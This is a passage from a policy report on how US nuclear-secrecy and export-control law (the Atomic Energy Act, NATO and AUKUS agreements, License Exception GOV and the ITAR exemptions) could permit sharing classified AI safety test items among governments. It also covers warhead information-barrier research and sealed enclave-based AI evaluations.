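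Some of the US-UK agreement's provisions on transferring materials and equipment used to expire unless the two governments renewed them. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-156* (2024), President Biden explained that the 2024 amendment would keep the whole agreement in force indefinitely. The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024 (*Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*, 2024).

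The wording of the US agreement with the United Kingdom comes closest to covering an AI test. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) lets the two governments exchange information that they jointly consider necessary for defence planning, training, delivery systems, military reactors or assessing potential enemies. Under the amendment, these purposes include support for nuclear threat reduction, which usually means work against nuclear terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. Testing whether a chatbot would help a terrorist build a bomb seems a reasonable example, and the two governments could agree that it is one.

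The amendment covers classified information and related technical data subject to either country's export controls. The two countries could therefore use one agreement to share an AI test on nuclear topics that combined secret answers with unclassified questions on centrifuge parts. The agreement would not cover biology questions, because the information has to be related to its nuclear purposes.

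If NNSA sent Britain its answer key for the nuclear version of process X, the imaginary step in making a weapon, the natural recipient would be Britain's weapons laboratory, the Atomic Weapons Establishment. UK AISI could take part if its staff had the right clearances and a secure place to run the model, but it could not simply add the questions to its ordinary tests.

Two of the agreement's limits would matter to a treaty. Britain can pass American information to another country or an international organisation only if the United States authorises it or has told Britain that it has already shared the same information with that recipient. Both governments must also review any publication that uses or derives from the exchanged information. If UK AISI used American questions to test a model, it might therefore need American approval before publishing even a short account of the results. Other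 parties to the treaty could then reasonably doubt that the account gave Britain's independent judgement.

### NATO: an international organisation that holds Restricted Data

NATO's agreement on atomic information is the closest precedent for a treaty secretariat. NATO members signed it in 1964 to replace a 1955 agreement. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 31 parties in its entry *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for co-operation*. Joining the alliance does not by itself give a country access. Finland joined NATO in April 2023 but became a party to this agreement only in June 2024.

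Under the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*, reproduced on Likumi.lv, the United States supplies most of the information. It gives NATO and its members what it considers necessary for the same four purposes as section 144(b), from defence plans to delivery systems. Recipients may use this information only for NATO plans and activities and for developing delivery systems in the alliance's common interest. The other members commit to sharing similar information only "to the extent they deem necessary".

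A technical annex lists the subjects more precisely. The text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag* (2020), includes the number, location and yield of weapons available to NATO, their effects, their safety features and the nuclear capabilities of potential enemies. It excludes military reactors and naval propulsion. A final item allows other information that American officials consider necessary for NATO and that the Atomic Energy Act lets them transfer.

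This annex was secret for 35 years after the agreement took effect in 1965. NATO declassified it in 2000 and the accompanying security annex in 1998, according to the State Department's page on the *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation* (1964). Governments can therefore publish a treaty while keeping the list of what they will share under it secret. This approach might suit a test whose list of topics is sensitive.

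The security rules are strict. Tractatenblad sets them out in enough detail to show what an American government has thought necessary before trusting an organisation with nuclear secrets:

- Only nationals of member states can have access, and they need both a security clearance and duties that require the information. Rank alone is never enough.
- Every document carries the marking ATOMAL and a note that it contains American atomic information. Except in emergencies, nobody may copy a Secret or Top Secret document without prior American approval.
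- By 31 March each year, every recipient reports which documents it received and where they went. It must certify that it has physically checked them all and explain any losses.
- NATO security staff inspect each recipient at least once every twelve months, and the United States receives copies of their reports. American security teams can also visit to see the arrangements for themselves.

The United States can tighten these limits at any time by specifying who may see an item and how widely it may be shared. NATO's Secretary General supervises security, but NATO does not own the information in any practical sense.

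These arrangements show that an international secretariat can hold Restricted Data for decades, but they would be hard to adapt to an AI treaty that includes America's rivals. Allies that depend on American nuclear protection have good reason to accept American inspectors and American control over copying. China would probably refuse both, and would want assurance that the United States could not withdraw or withhold test items at will.

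The agreement would also be poorly suited to sharing weapons-knowledge questions within NATO. Its list concerns the use of nuclear weapons much more than how to make them. An assessment of how an enemy state might use AI in its nuclear programme could perhaps qualify as information on potential enemies, but a general test for chatbots would have to qualify as necessary for NATO's defence.

### Australia: reactor secrets for a state without nuclear weapons

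Australia receives Restricted Data under AUKUS, its 2021 security partnership with Britain and the United States. It has never had nuclear weapons, so it could not meet the "substantial progress" test, but that test does not apply to military reactors. For reactor data, Australia needs only to contribute substantially to mutual defence, and it has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1951.

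In November 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States signed an agreement to exchange naval nuclear propulsion information, including some Restricted Data, so that they could discuss which submarines Australia should acquire. It entered into force in February 2022. A broader agreement replaced it in January 2025 and also allows Britain and the United States to transfer reactors, equipment and fuel to Australia. The fuel will arrive inside sealed, welded power units, and Australia has said that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme.

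The agreement allows sharing only for a narrow purpose. Australian engineers can learn how to operate and maintain a submarine reactor, but the agreement does not entitle them to information on warheads. It also would not cover the answer key for process X, even though the key and the reactor information are both Restricted Data and the same Australian official might have clearance to see both.

Civil information can also be shared under section 144(a), which permits sharing Restricted Data on the production of special nuclear material as long as the data does not concern the design or fabrication of weapons. For example, a 1999 agreement let Australia and the United States cooperate on SILEX, a laser enrichment method developed by an Australian company, which involved some Restricted Data.

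This distinction could affect which test answers the United States can share. It might be able to send the answer key to a non-nuclear state under a civil agreement if process X were a step in enriching uranium, but not if it were a step in shaping the core of a bomb. Developers who group both questions under "nuclear" would have to separate them before sharing the test. The Energy Department would still have reason to hesitate over the enrichment answer, since obtaining the fissile material is one of the hardest parts of making a nuclear weapon.

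### Russia: a legal route that nobody used

In September 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and fissile material. Each government wanted evidence that the other was reducing its arsenal and keeping the material secure. But much of the American information was Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, and the exceptions for allies could not apply to Russia because it was not contributing to mutual defence with the United States.

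Congress changed the law within about a week. The amendment of 5 October 1994 added section 144(d), which requires the President to find that an exchange will promote the security of both countries and will not pose an unreasonable risk. The other country need not be an ally or have made progress in developing weapons. Congress also suspended its sixty-day review of such agreements. After it changed the provision twice in 1996, the suspension ran until 1 October 1997.

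The United States presented proposals in 1995, and the presidents repeated their commitment that May. Russia broke off the talks later in the year, saying it needed to review its policy, and the talks never resumed. Neither side received any classified stockpile data under the planned agreement.

The Russian government gave no full public explanation. Its security services were probably reluctant to reveal so much, and relations were getting worse as NATO prepared to take in new members. American officials had also already released a good deal of information about their nuclear programme, while Russia still kept most of its own secret, so an equal exchange would have required a much larger change from Russia.

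Congress had removed the main legal obstacle a year earlier, so American law does not explain the failure. A separate, more modest agreement in December 1994 did let the two countries exchange unclassified technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure. These precedents suggest that rivals in an AI treaty would have trouble sharing secret answer keys, but they are fairly encouraging for unclassified work on how to run a test.

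### How a later treaty could override the Act

All these agreements work within the Atomic Energy Act. Section 121, however, suspends any part of the Act that conflicts with an "international arrangement" made after 30 August 1954, for as long as the conflict lasts. Section 122, as codified in the U.S. Code, also requires the Energy Department to give "maximum effect" to the policies in such arrangements.

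The U.S. Code defines the international arrangements that can displace section 144 as treaties in force and international agreements that Congress has approved. It expressly excludes agreements for cooperation. Britain's agreement therefore cannot displace section 144. Although it was submitted to Congress, Congress let it take effect without approving it. A treaty on AI endorsed by two-thirds of the Senate could displace section 144, and so could an agreement approved by ordinary majorities in both houses.

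Congress has included a rule like Section 121 in the Atomic Energy Act since 1946, when it still hoped for international control of atomic energy. If the United States had joined a world atomic authority, the treaty might have required it to hand over information that the Act kept secret. The rule would have prevented the Act from blocking the treaty.

The section applies only when a treaty actually conflicts with the Act. If an AI treaty requires each party to give a secretariat the answer keys to its nuclear questions, which the Act forbids, the treaty overrides the ban. If the treaty instead requires each party to share whatever its laws permit, the United States can comply by sharing nothing, and the ban remains in force. Negotiators often add such wording to win over nervous governments, but here it would defeat the purpose of requiring parties to share.

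The United States seems never to have used section 121 to release Restricted Data, so the section's exact scope is uncertain. It would probably suspend the Act's criminal offences as well as its ban on exchange, since both are in the same statute. It would not suspend the president's ordinary classification rules, which come from a separate order, though a president who had ratified the treaty could change those. If the United States later left the treaty, the Act would apply again in full, but the other parties would still know the answers.

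### Whether any existing route covers an AI test

The best route depends on the recipient. The table covers the case where NNSA wants to share the answer key for process X and the step concerns the weapon itself.

| Recipient | Most promising route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The existing 1958 agreement | Both governments must treat AI testing as threat reduction |
| Australia | A new agreement under section 144(b) or (d) | The AUKUS agreement covers only naval propulsion |
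| NATO | The existing 1964 agreement | The key must serve NATO's defence plans or activities |
| Russia or China | A new agreement under section 144(d) | The President must find that sharing is safe and serves both countries |
| A worldwide body | A treaty that overrides the Act under section 121 | The Senate or both houses must approve a duty to disclose |

The verification route may be more useful than its history suggests. Section 144(d) allows the Energy Department, of which NNSA is part, to share Restricted Data necessary for "the verification of a treaty". The wording does not explicitly limit this to treaties about nuclear weapons. If an AI treaty limited models that scored above an agreed level, checking a model's score would be verification in the ordinary sense.

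A cautious lawyer would raise three objections. The other purposes on the list all concern nuclear weapons, fissile material or related data, so Congress probably had nuclear treaties in mind. The Act elsewhere distinguishes a treaty from an international agreement approved by Congress, which suggests that an AI agreement without the Senate's two-thirds vote might not count. The data must also be "necessary", and it would be hard to argue that the parties needed the answer key if they could check a score without reading it.

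These objections seem manageable if the President and Congress both want the exchange. The President could state his interpretation when he submits the agreement, and Congress could reject the agreement during the sixty days or amend the Act to remove the doubt, much as it did for Russia in 1994. Without political support, even a strong legal argument for the verification route would achieve little.

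However, this route allows sharing only with "another nation". To share a key with twenty treaty parties, the United States would need twenty agreements, or one agreement that satisfied section 123 for each party. The promise that section 123 requires would also prevent two parties from discussing a disputed answer with each other unless the United States had authorised both to do so.

The present Act gives a worldwide body almost no way to receive nuclear secrets. Such a body is not a nation, and section 144(b) accepts an organisation only if it is a regional defence organisation to which the United States belongs. The U.S. Code's *International atomic pool* lets the President cooperate with a "group of nations", but only on non-military uses and only with the civil information in section 144(a). At best, a secretariat might receive a test question about enrichment this way, but it would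 have to make the strained argument that testing whether AI models help people build bombs is cooperation in the non-military uses of atomic energy.

In February 1996 Congress also barred the Energy Department from letting the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites, into a US nuclear weapons facility until the Secretary of Energy certifies that the visit will reveal no Restricted Data. An AI secretariat with a similarly broad membership would be asking for the information this rule protects.

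Even if a new treaty used section 121, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still forbid the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to help any other state acquire nuclear weapons. An answer key that explained how to get past a hard step in making a bomb could count as such help if the new treaty's secretariat gave it to all members. The risk would be much smaller if only staff from nuclear-weapon states saw the key, but most of the new treaty's parties would then have to rely on a test they could not read. Section 121 also would not help states share the chemical and biological questions, because it displaces only the Atomic Energy Act and leaves the EAR and the ITAR in force.

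## Exemptions from export controls for treaty bodies and allies

The United States has already relaxed parts of the EAR and the ITAR for some international inspectors and close allies through an EAR provision called Licence Exception GOV, two defence trade treaties signed in 2007, and a newer ITAR exemption for its AUKUS partners, Australia and Britain. These arrangements could serve as models for sharing a test's chemical and biological questions.

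### What Licence Exception GOV permits

A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions send a controlled item abroad without applying to BIS. Licence Exception GOV covers governments and a few international organisations, and eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives its terms as of June 2026.

| Recipient | What it can receive | Main limits |
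|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate | Equipment and software for official inspections | No technology; the agency must keep control of the items |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Equipment, software and some technology | Only for inspections and verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
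| Agencies of "cooperating governments" and NATO | Most EAR items, for official use | No items controlled for nuclear non-proliferation reasons, and none from the EAR's "Very Sensitive List" |
| US government agencies, and their programmes with other governments or international bodies | Most EAR items | Stricter terms when a private contractor sends the item |

Under License Exception GOV, the IAEA may take American equipment into any country for an inspection, as long as it keeps control of the equipment and returns it to one of three named offices when it is no longer needed. This part of GOV covers equipment and software but not technology. An answer key counts as technology, so it would not be covered. A program that runs an AI test might qualify as software, but probably not if it came with a readable copy of the answers.

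The terms for chemical weapons inspectors are much more generous. Americans can use controlled technology to train OPCW inspectors, and can explain it to them aloud during an inspection, in the United States or abroad. Nearly every country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, including China, Russia and Iran, so the OPCW provision is the best evidence that the United States will sometimes let a body whose members include its rivals receive controlled know-how without a licence.

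An AI testing body could not use the OPCW provision as written. The OPCW itself could perhaps use a chemical test item in a training course for its inspectors, but running that item on commercial AI models to enforce a different treaty would not be an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Biology has no equivalent provision, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The GOV exception applies only to the EAR, so know-how covered by the ITAR would still need State Department authorisation.

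The OPCW provision excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States. Transcripts from an American AI model would raise a similar problem for a treaty, because inspectors would want to take them home as evidence, and they might contain something the United States did not intend to release.

### Whether an AI testing body could use GOV

"Cooperating governments" are the governments of a listed group of countries, mostly US allies, plus those of Singapore and Taiwan. UK AISI is a British government agency, so it could receive most EAR-controlled test items under this exemption. That would add little for biology, because most of the relevant know-how can already go to Britain without a licence. The exemption could matter more for Singapore, which does not belong to the Australia Group. If Singapore's AI institute counts as a government agency, an American developer might be able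 to send it a biological answer key that would otherwise need a licence.

An intergovernmental organisation qualifies for the exemption only if it is civilian and all its members are cooperating governments. The EAR give the United Nations and the World Bank as examples of bodies that do not qualify. The existing network of AI institutes would not qualify either, even if it became a formal organisation and never admitted China, because one of its members, Kenya, is not a cooperating government.

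Bloomfield and colleagues describe GOV as covering foreign agencies and international organisations that work with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence. The June 2026 text has no provision in those terms. Its closest provision lets a US agency export items to carry out a government programme with foreign governments or international organisations, provided the programme is "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means".

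This provision seems the most promising part of GOV for a worldwide treaty. If a treaty or statute authorised the programme, CAISI could perhaps send its own biology questions to an international secretariat without a licence. The recipients need not be allies, but the provision bars sending such items to the military, police or intelligence services of a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

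However, an agency cannot use the provision to forward items on behalf of a private company. To send Anthropic's questions to the secretariat, CAISI would have to make them part of a test that the US government was running. GOV also lets government contractors send items directly for a cooperative programme, but not items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons.

GOV also permits exports that the Defense or Energy Department directs in writing, and technology transfers that a government contract provides for. Neither provision repeats the exclusion for chemical and biological items. A developer's lawyer might therefore suggest that NNSA, as part of the Energy Department, direct the company to send a biology test to London. The wording supports this reading, but BIS could reasonably object that it would make the exclusion for contractors almost pointless. A developer would be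 wise to ask BIS first, but doing so would remove some of the benefit of not needing a licence.

### The 2007 defence trade treaties

The treaties with Britain and Australia addressed the stricter ITAR controls. The governments would approve in advance a group of trusted recipients called the "Approved Community". Members could then exchange eligible military equipment and technical data for agreed purposes without a license for each transfer.

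The UK government's *United Kingdom / United States of America Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020), a guide for British users, sets out four main conditions:

- **Recipients.** Government sites need British accreditation, and private companies need the approval of both governments. Staff need a security clearance and a need to know. Nationals of countries under US arms restrictions, including dual nationals, also need American permission.
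- **Purpose.** The transfer must support joint military or counter-terrorism operations, a joint security or defence programme, an agreed project for the British government, or a US government use.
- **Handling.** Unclassified American material receives a "Restricted" marking and comes under Britain's Official Secrets Act. Recipients must keep records for at least five years.
- **Onward transfer.** With limited exceptions, both governments must approve before anyone passes the material outside the community.

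UK AISI might qualify for this arrangement if the two governments added AI testing to their joint security programmes. The institute would have to withhold the test from some of its foreign staff, and it would need American approval to share it with a treaty secretariat. The handling rule would also turn an unclassified answer key into a protected document as soon as it reached Britain, which might reassure the American agency that sent it.

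Both treaties took years to come into use. The United States signed the British one in June 2007 and the Australian one that September. The US Senate did not approve them until 2010, after its foreign relations committee issued *Defense Trade Cooperation Treaties with the United Kingdom and Australia* (2010). Congress also passed an implementing law, the Security Cooperation Act, and the State Department then had to write a matching ITAR exemption for each treaty.

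The British treaty entered into force on 13 April 2012, almost five years after signature, according to the State Department's *Implementation of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2013). The Australian treaty followed on 16 May 2013, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia-US Defence Trade Cooperation Treaty* records that Australia's implementing law took effect three weeks later. If an AI treaty's test-sharing rules took this long to enter into force, the first test shared under them would probably have been written for models no longer in use.

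### How much companies used the treaties

The Australian Government's *Post Implementation Review* (2015) has the best figures. By June 2015 the Australian part of the community had 48 members, 36 companies and 12 government agencies. In a survey that March, 22 of the 45 members at the time replied, and only six of those (27.3%) had ever used the treaty.

The figure is low partly because the survey took place less than two years after the treaty entered into force, when some members were still waiting for security clearances. Twenty of the 22 said they would recommend the treaty to other companies, although most of them could not have been speaking from experience. One respondent wanted more outreach in the United States because of "a high level of reluctance and fear of using the Treaty" there, and an exemption is of little use if American suppliers prefer the safety of an individual licence.

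The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, later concluded that, more than ten years after entering into force, the treaties had largely failed to deliver their promised benefits. One of the officials and industry people it interviewed called the treaties "completely useless", and the centre reported that lawyers often advised clients never to use them. Its account is not neutral, because it was arguing for looser American controls. It also gives no transaction figures, but its findings are consistent with the survey.

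The centre places much of the blame on Congress. Successive administrations believed that the treaties needed no implementing law, but congressional staff insisted on one. The resulting Act limited what the treaties covered and, by the centre's account, prevented later administrations from changing the implementing arrangements without new legislation. Officials could still add projects to the lists of approved activities, and the Australian review reports that they did.

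Government bodies may have found the treaties more useful than companies did. One anonymous respondent to the Australian survey called the treaty "a game changer" for federal agencies working on law enforcement, security and counter-terrorism. This is only one comment, but it may be relevant to AI institutes, which have more in common with those agencies than with companies that make aircraft parts.

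### The AUKUS exemption

Congress tried again in December 2023, when it told the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most ITAR licensing once they met certain conditions, including having export controls comparable to those of the United States. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) created the exemption, which took effect on 1 September 2024.

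Meeting the comparability condition required new law in Australia. A 2018 review had found that comparing the Australian and American systems "was not possible or useful", because they were so different and the American one was so complex. *A missed opportunity* (Walker-Munro, 2024) recounts that the Australian government nevertheless rewrote its rules quickly in early 2024 to align them with the American ones. The amended law makes it an offence to supply controlled technology to some foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the American rule on deemed exports. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS Announces First Pillar II Signature Project* dates the new offences to 1 March 2025. Britain issued an open general licence for trade with the other two countries. In August 2024, it also exchanged diplomatic notes with Washington to prepare for the exemption (UK government, 2024).

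Comparability has a drawback for an AI treaty. An Australian institute can now receive American military know-how more easily, but it has less freedom to show controlled material to a Brazilian or Indian colleague. If other countries adopted similar rules to qualify for American exemptions, allies could share more easily with each other but less easily with everyone else.

eCFR's *§ 126.7 Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* requires the sender and the recipient each to be a US person registered with the State Department, a national government agency of Australia, the UK or the US, or an approved "Authorized User". UK AISI should therefore qualify as a government agency, without becoming an Authorized User. The activity must take place in, or be directed to, the territory of these three countries, so the exemption does not cover sending a test to a secretariat in Geneva. The State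 Department declined to add Canada because Congress had not included it in the new law, so the exemption does not help the Canadian in San Francisco.

The exemption covers technical data and can cover classified material if the parties also follow the usual security rules. The State Department removed a reference to Restricted Data from its draft only because another part of the ITAR already dealt with it. The exemption does not replace an agreement for cooperation.

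The State Department's final rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), reported that more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorised Users. That is far more than had joined the Australian part of the 2007 arrangement by mid-2015, but it measures enrolment, not use. Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025) quotes the British MP Fred Thomas, who in September 2025 summarised what companies were telling his committee: "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything."

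The two governments seem to agree that companies could use the exemption more. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026) describes letters of 18 February 2026 in which Australian and American officials confirmed, without changing the law, that they wanted to make maximum use of the available exemptions.

### Weapons questions and the excluded list

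Bloomfield and colleagues state that information on biological agents falls outside the ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* confirms this for Britain and Australia. It lists the technologies excluded from the AUKUS exemption, which include the Munitions List entries for chemical and biological agents, directly related technical data and services, and all of Category XVI, which covers articles related to nuclear weapons.

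The AUKUS exemption therefore excludes much of the weapons knowledge that is most important to test AI models for. If a test question is about "process X", a step in growing a virus modified for military use, the answer key is technical data about an excluded agent, and an American developer could not use the exemption to send it to UK AISI. The exemption would add almost nothing for an ordinary listed virus either, because the developer would probably need no licence to send the answer key to Britain.

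The excluded list also affects services, even those that involve no American information. One company asked the State Department about an American firm that advises Australia's defence department using only classified information supplied by Australia. The State Department replied that the firm's advice could still be an excluded service, because the State Department also regulates how Americans use their expertise. By the same reasoning, an American weapons specialist might need authorisation to help UK AISI write or grade questions about an excluded agent, even if every fact in the questions came from a British laboratory.

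The State Department may still grant a licence for items on the list. Over three months, it compared licence requests for Britain and Australia with the list and found that about 18% involved excluded items. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. This is faster than the month or more that Bloomfield and colleagues give for a first authorisation, and British evaluators might be able to fit that wait into a three-week test if the developer applied early. But the average covers everything from missile parts to submarine designs, and a request to share instructions for weaponising anthrax could easily take longer.

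Another ITAR exemption, § 126.4, covers some transfers by or for the US government. The State Department mentions it as a possible route for submarine technology that the AUKUS list excludes. CAISI might be able to use it to send a weapons question to UK AISI as part of an official programme, though the department has not said so. As with GOV, the exemption would be easier to use if the US government, rather than a developer, conducted the exchange.

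### Comparing the exemptions

| Exemption | Legal instrument | Who qualifies | What stays excluded | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV | BIS regulation | Named inspectorates, cooperating governments, NATO and US agencies | Depends on the recipient; the IAEA gets no technology | No treaty signature needed |
| 2007 treaties | Treaties, an Act of Congress and ITAR rules | Approved British or Australian bodies and eligible American ones | Listed items, and any use the governments have not agreed | Nearly five years for Britain and over five and a half for Australia, from signature to entry into force |
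| AUKUS exemption | An Act of Congress, an ITAR rule and comparable foreign law | National agencies, registered US persons and Authorised Users | Chemical and biological agents, nuclear weapons items and other listed technology | About three years from the AUKUS announcement, or eight months from the Act |

A regulation is the quickest of these instruments to create and the easiest to change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended licence exception GOV eleven times between 2014 and 2024. It could add an AI testing body to the exception without Senate approval, unless a statute prevented it, but it could also remove that body later. Its general rules already deny every licence exception to exporters whose permission to use one has been suspended or revoked. After the June 2026 order, other governments might want a firmer commitment than a regulation that one department can rewrite.

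A permanent treaty would offer more security, but the 2007 treaties show that a government can keep such a commitment for years without making it very useful. The parties would need a way to add test questions and recipients without going back to their legislatures each time.

They would also have to agree on what to exclude. Australia, Britain and the United States each keep their own list of technologies excluded from AUKUS trade. The State Department says these lists will never match perfectly because the three countries' export controls differ. Test developers circulating a jointly written CBRN test among the three would therefore have to check each question against three lists. If a treaty had twenty parties, each with its own list, the questions all of them could share might be mostly the easy ones.

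## Testing without disclosure: warhead inspection research and sealed AI tests

States that cannot lawfully exchange their hardest test questions might still be able to exchange the results. A sealed machine would hold the test, run it on a model and release only a verdict. The test would use the secret questions themselves, whereas NNSA and Anthropic used synthetic prompts to avoid releasing them. Nuclear weapons inspectors have worked since the 1990s on the very similar problem of confirming facts about warhead material that its owners could not lawfully describe to them.

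### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative, a joint study of how the agency could monitor plutonium and enriched uranium from the two countries' weapons programmes. Once a country had submitted material, it could not take it back. Some of the material would still be in the shape of weapon parts, and Shea (2001) explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that neither country could declare the properties of such parts without violating its own laws and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Converting everything to unclassified forms first would have been very slow, as the two countries expected to need about 20 years to process 34 tonnes of plutonium each.

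Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the initiative. His later article, *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes four levels of ambition that the working group considered, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The group chose the second level, in which inspectors would confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium but would not try to establish that it came from a warhead.

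The experts first looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret, but every method they considered could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They decided to use accurate instruments anyway and hide the readings from inspectors.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the version that American, Russian and IAEA specialists designed together. It would check whether a container holds plutonium, whether there is less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons, and whether the mass is above a minimum agreed for the site.

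The measurement works as follows:

1. The host puts a closed container into a shielded chamber, so inspectors never see what is inside.
2. A gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter take readings, which are secret. The computers hold them only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
3. A simple program calculates the isotope ratio and the mass, and compares each with its agreed limit. The limits are not secret.
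4. A one-way link carries the outcomes to a display, which shows yes or no for each question.
5. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power and the readings disappear.

If the true ratio is 0.06, the inspector learns only that it is below 0.1.

The designers also gave the system an open mode, in which inspectors could see every reading from a harmless sample. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode it was in, so it could not easily be rigged to give correct readings only in open mode. In 2000, American scientists used a prototype to measure a real nuclear weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. The Russians then chose one of the earlier reference samples to be measured again in secure mode, to check that the results stayed the same.

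Secrecy made the prototypes hard to repair. Langner and colleagues report that intermittent faults took a long time to track down because they appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where diagnostic information was available. A sealed AI test would have the same problem, since an error log detailed enough to diagnose a crash may include the test item that caused it.

### Certifying the secrecy and authenticating the result

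An information barrier must keep classified information from the inspector while convincing the inspector that the display is accurate, according to *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), a Los Alamos paper. The host certifies that the equipment will not reveal classified information. The inspector authenticates the equipment, which means checking that it is genuine and works as it should.

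When one side checks the inspection equipment, the other side can lose confidence in it. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) explains that if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the host would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might never have returned it. If the host had accepted the equipment, the IAEA would then have had to make sure that nobody had tampered with it. Under the 2001 plan, the host country was to manufacture and certify the instruments, so inspectors would have had to rely on equipment built by the country they were inspecting. Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

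Inspectors normally test an instrument on samples from the stock they are checking. Here the stock was secret, so they could use only unclassified samples, which might be very different from it. The parties planned to make reference pieces of plutonium that would pass and fail each question in turn. All three parties eventually agreed to design, build and test the equipment together.

Nobody put the system into use. Shea recalls that Russia and the United States were close to concluding a model inspection agreement in November 2001, but that the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors. He wrote in a later conference abstract that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". In September 2002 the parties closed the initiative and declared its task complete.

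In its final report, the working group found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. This was somewhat optimistic, because the parties were still working out how to authenticate the equipment. They also had not agreed on who would pay, or on when material became permanently unusable for weapons. Mayhew thinks they could probably have settled these questions with more time. American and Russian laboratories continued to develop a prototype until 2010, and their demonstration of it satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have needed to authenticate it.

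### What Britain and Norway found

Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007, in the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They could not discuss anything about real warheads, which makes their work a good comparison for a treaty whose members have very different secrets. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes they designed together from standard electronic parts. A green light meant that the declared radioactive material was present, and a red light meant that there was too little of it or none.

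Britain and Norway tried both prototypes in a 2009 exercise in Norway, with cobalt-60 in a mock bomb. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector. The designers had a partial answer to the authentication problem. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap out any module, then take the removed one away and examine it thoroughly. A host that had tampered with some modules would not know which ones the inspectors would pick. However, the exercise did not include authentication of equipment that the host supplied.

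By 2012 the device could measure plutonium, and the team tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, but then had to modify it to improve its accuracy. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to find out which was easier to authenticate. The two countries' 2015 report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, still calls the device a "research tool" and warns that several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection.

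Some of the difficulty lay outside the device. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, the host would not explain how its containers were built or provide plans of the building. The inspectors could not rule out that the host might "spoof" the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Even an accurate result is of little use if the wrong object is inspected. At a 2011 workshop in London, delegates from 13 other countries discussed this "initialization problem", or how to know that an object entering the inspection system is what its owner claims.

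Researchers are still working on authentication. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) tests an information barrier made from analogue electronics, because nobody can currently inspect a modern digital chip completely. The device could tell highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake with high confidence. An AI test cannot use this approach because large models run only on modern digital chips.

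### Sealed AI tests

In a sealed AI test, the model corresponds to the plutonium in a warhead inspection, and the test corresponds to the detector. The model and the test usually belong to different parties. The test's owner does not want the developer to read the questions, and the developer does not want anyone to copy the model's weights.

Most designs use a secure enclave, a protected environment on a processor that encrypts its memory with a key the computer's owner cannot read. The chip signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, using a private key that its manufacturer vouches for. Each party checks the fingerprint against the program that both have approved, and only then sends its encrypted secret to the enclave. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

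The first trials protected little of value. In 2024 UK AISI, Anthropic and the software group OpenMined ran one with GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of biology data. *Attestable Audits* (2025) went further by running three safety benchmarks on a compressed model in an enclave and binding the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Someone who later doubted the result could check that nobody had replaced any of them. Compression slightly lowered the model's benchmark performance, which might matter for a model close to a treaty threshold.

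*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a pilot that used assets both sides wanted to protect. The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, among other subjects. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was the evaluator. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

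Trask and colleagues put the extra computing cost below 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck. This is encouraging, but the pilot was still some way from a treaty test:

- Google could not easily rewrite all its software with public components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.
- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Google also owned the model and the cloud.
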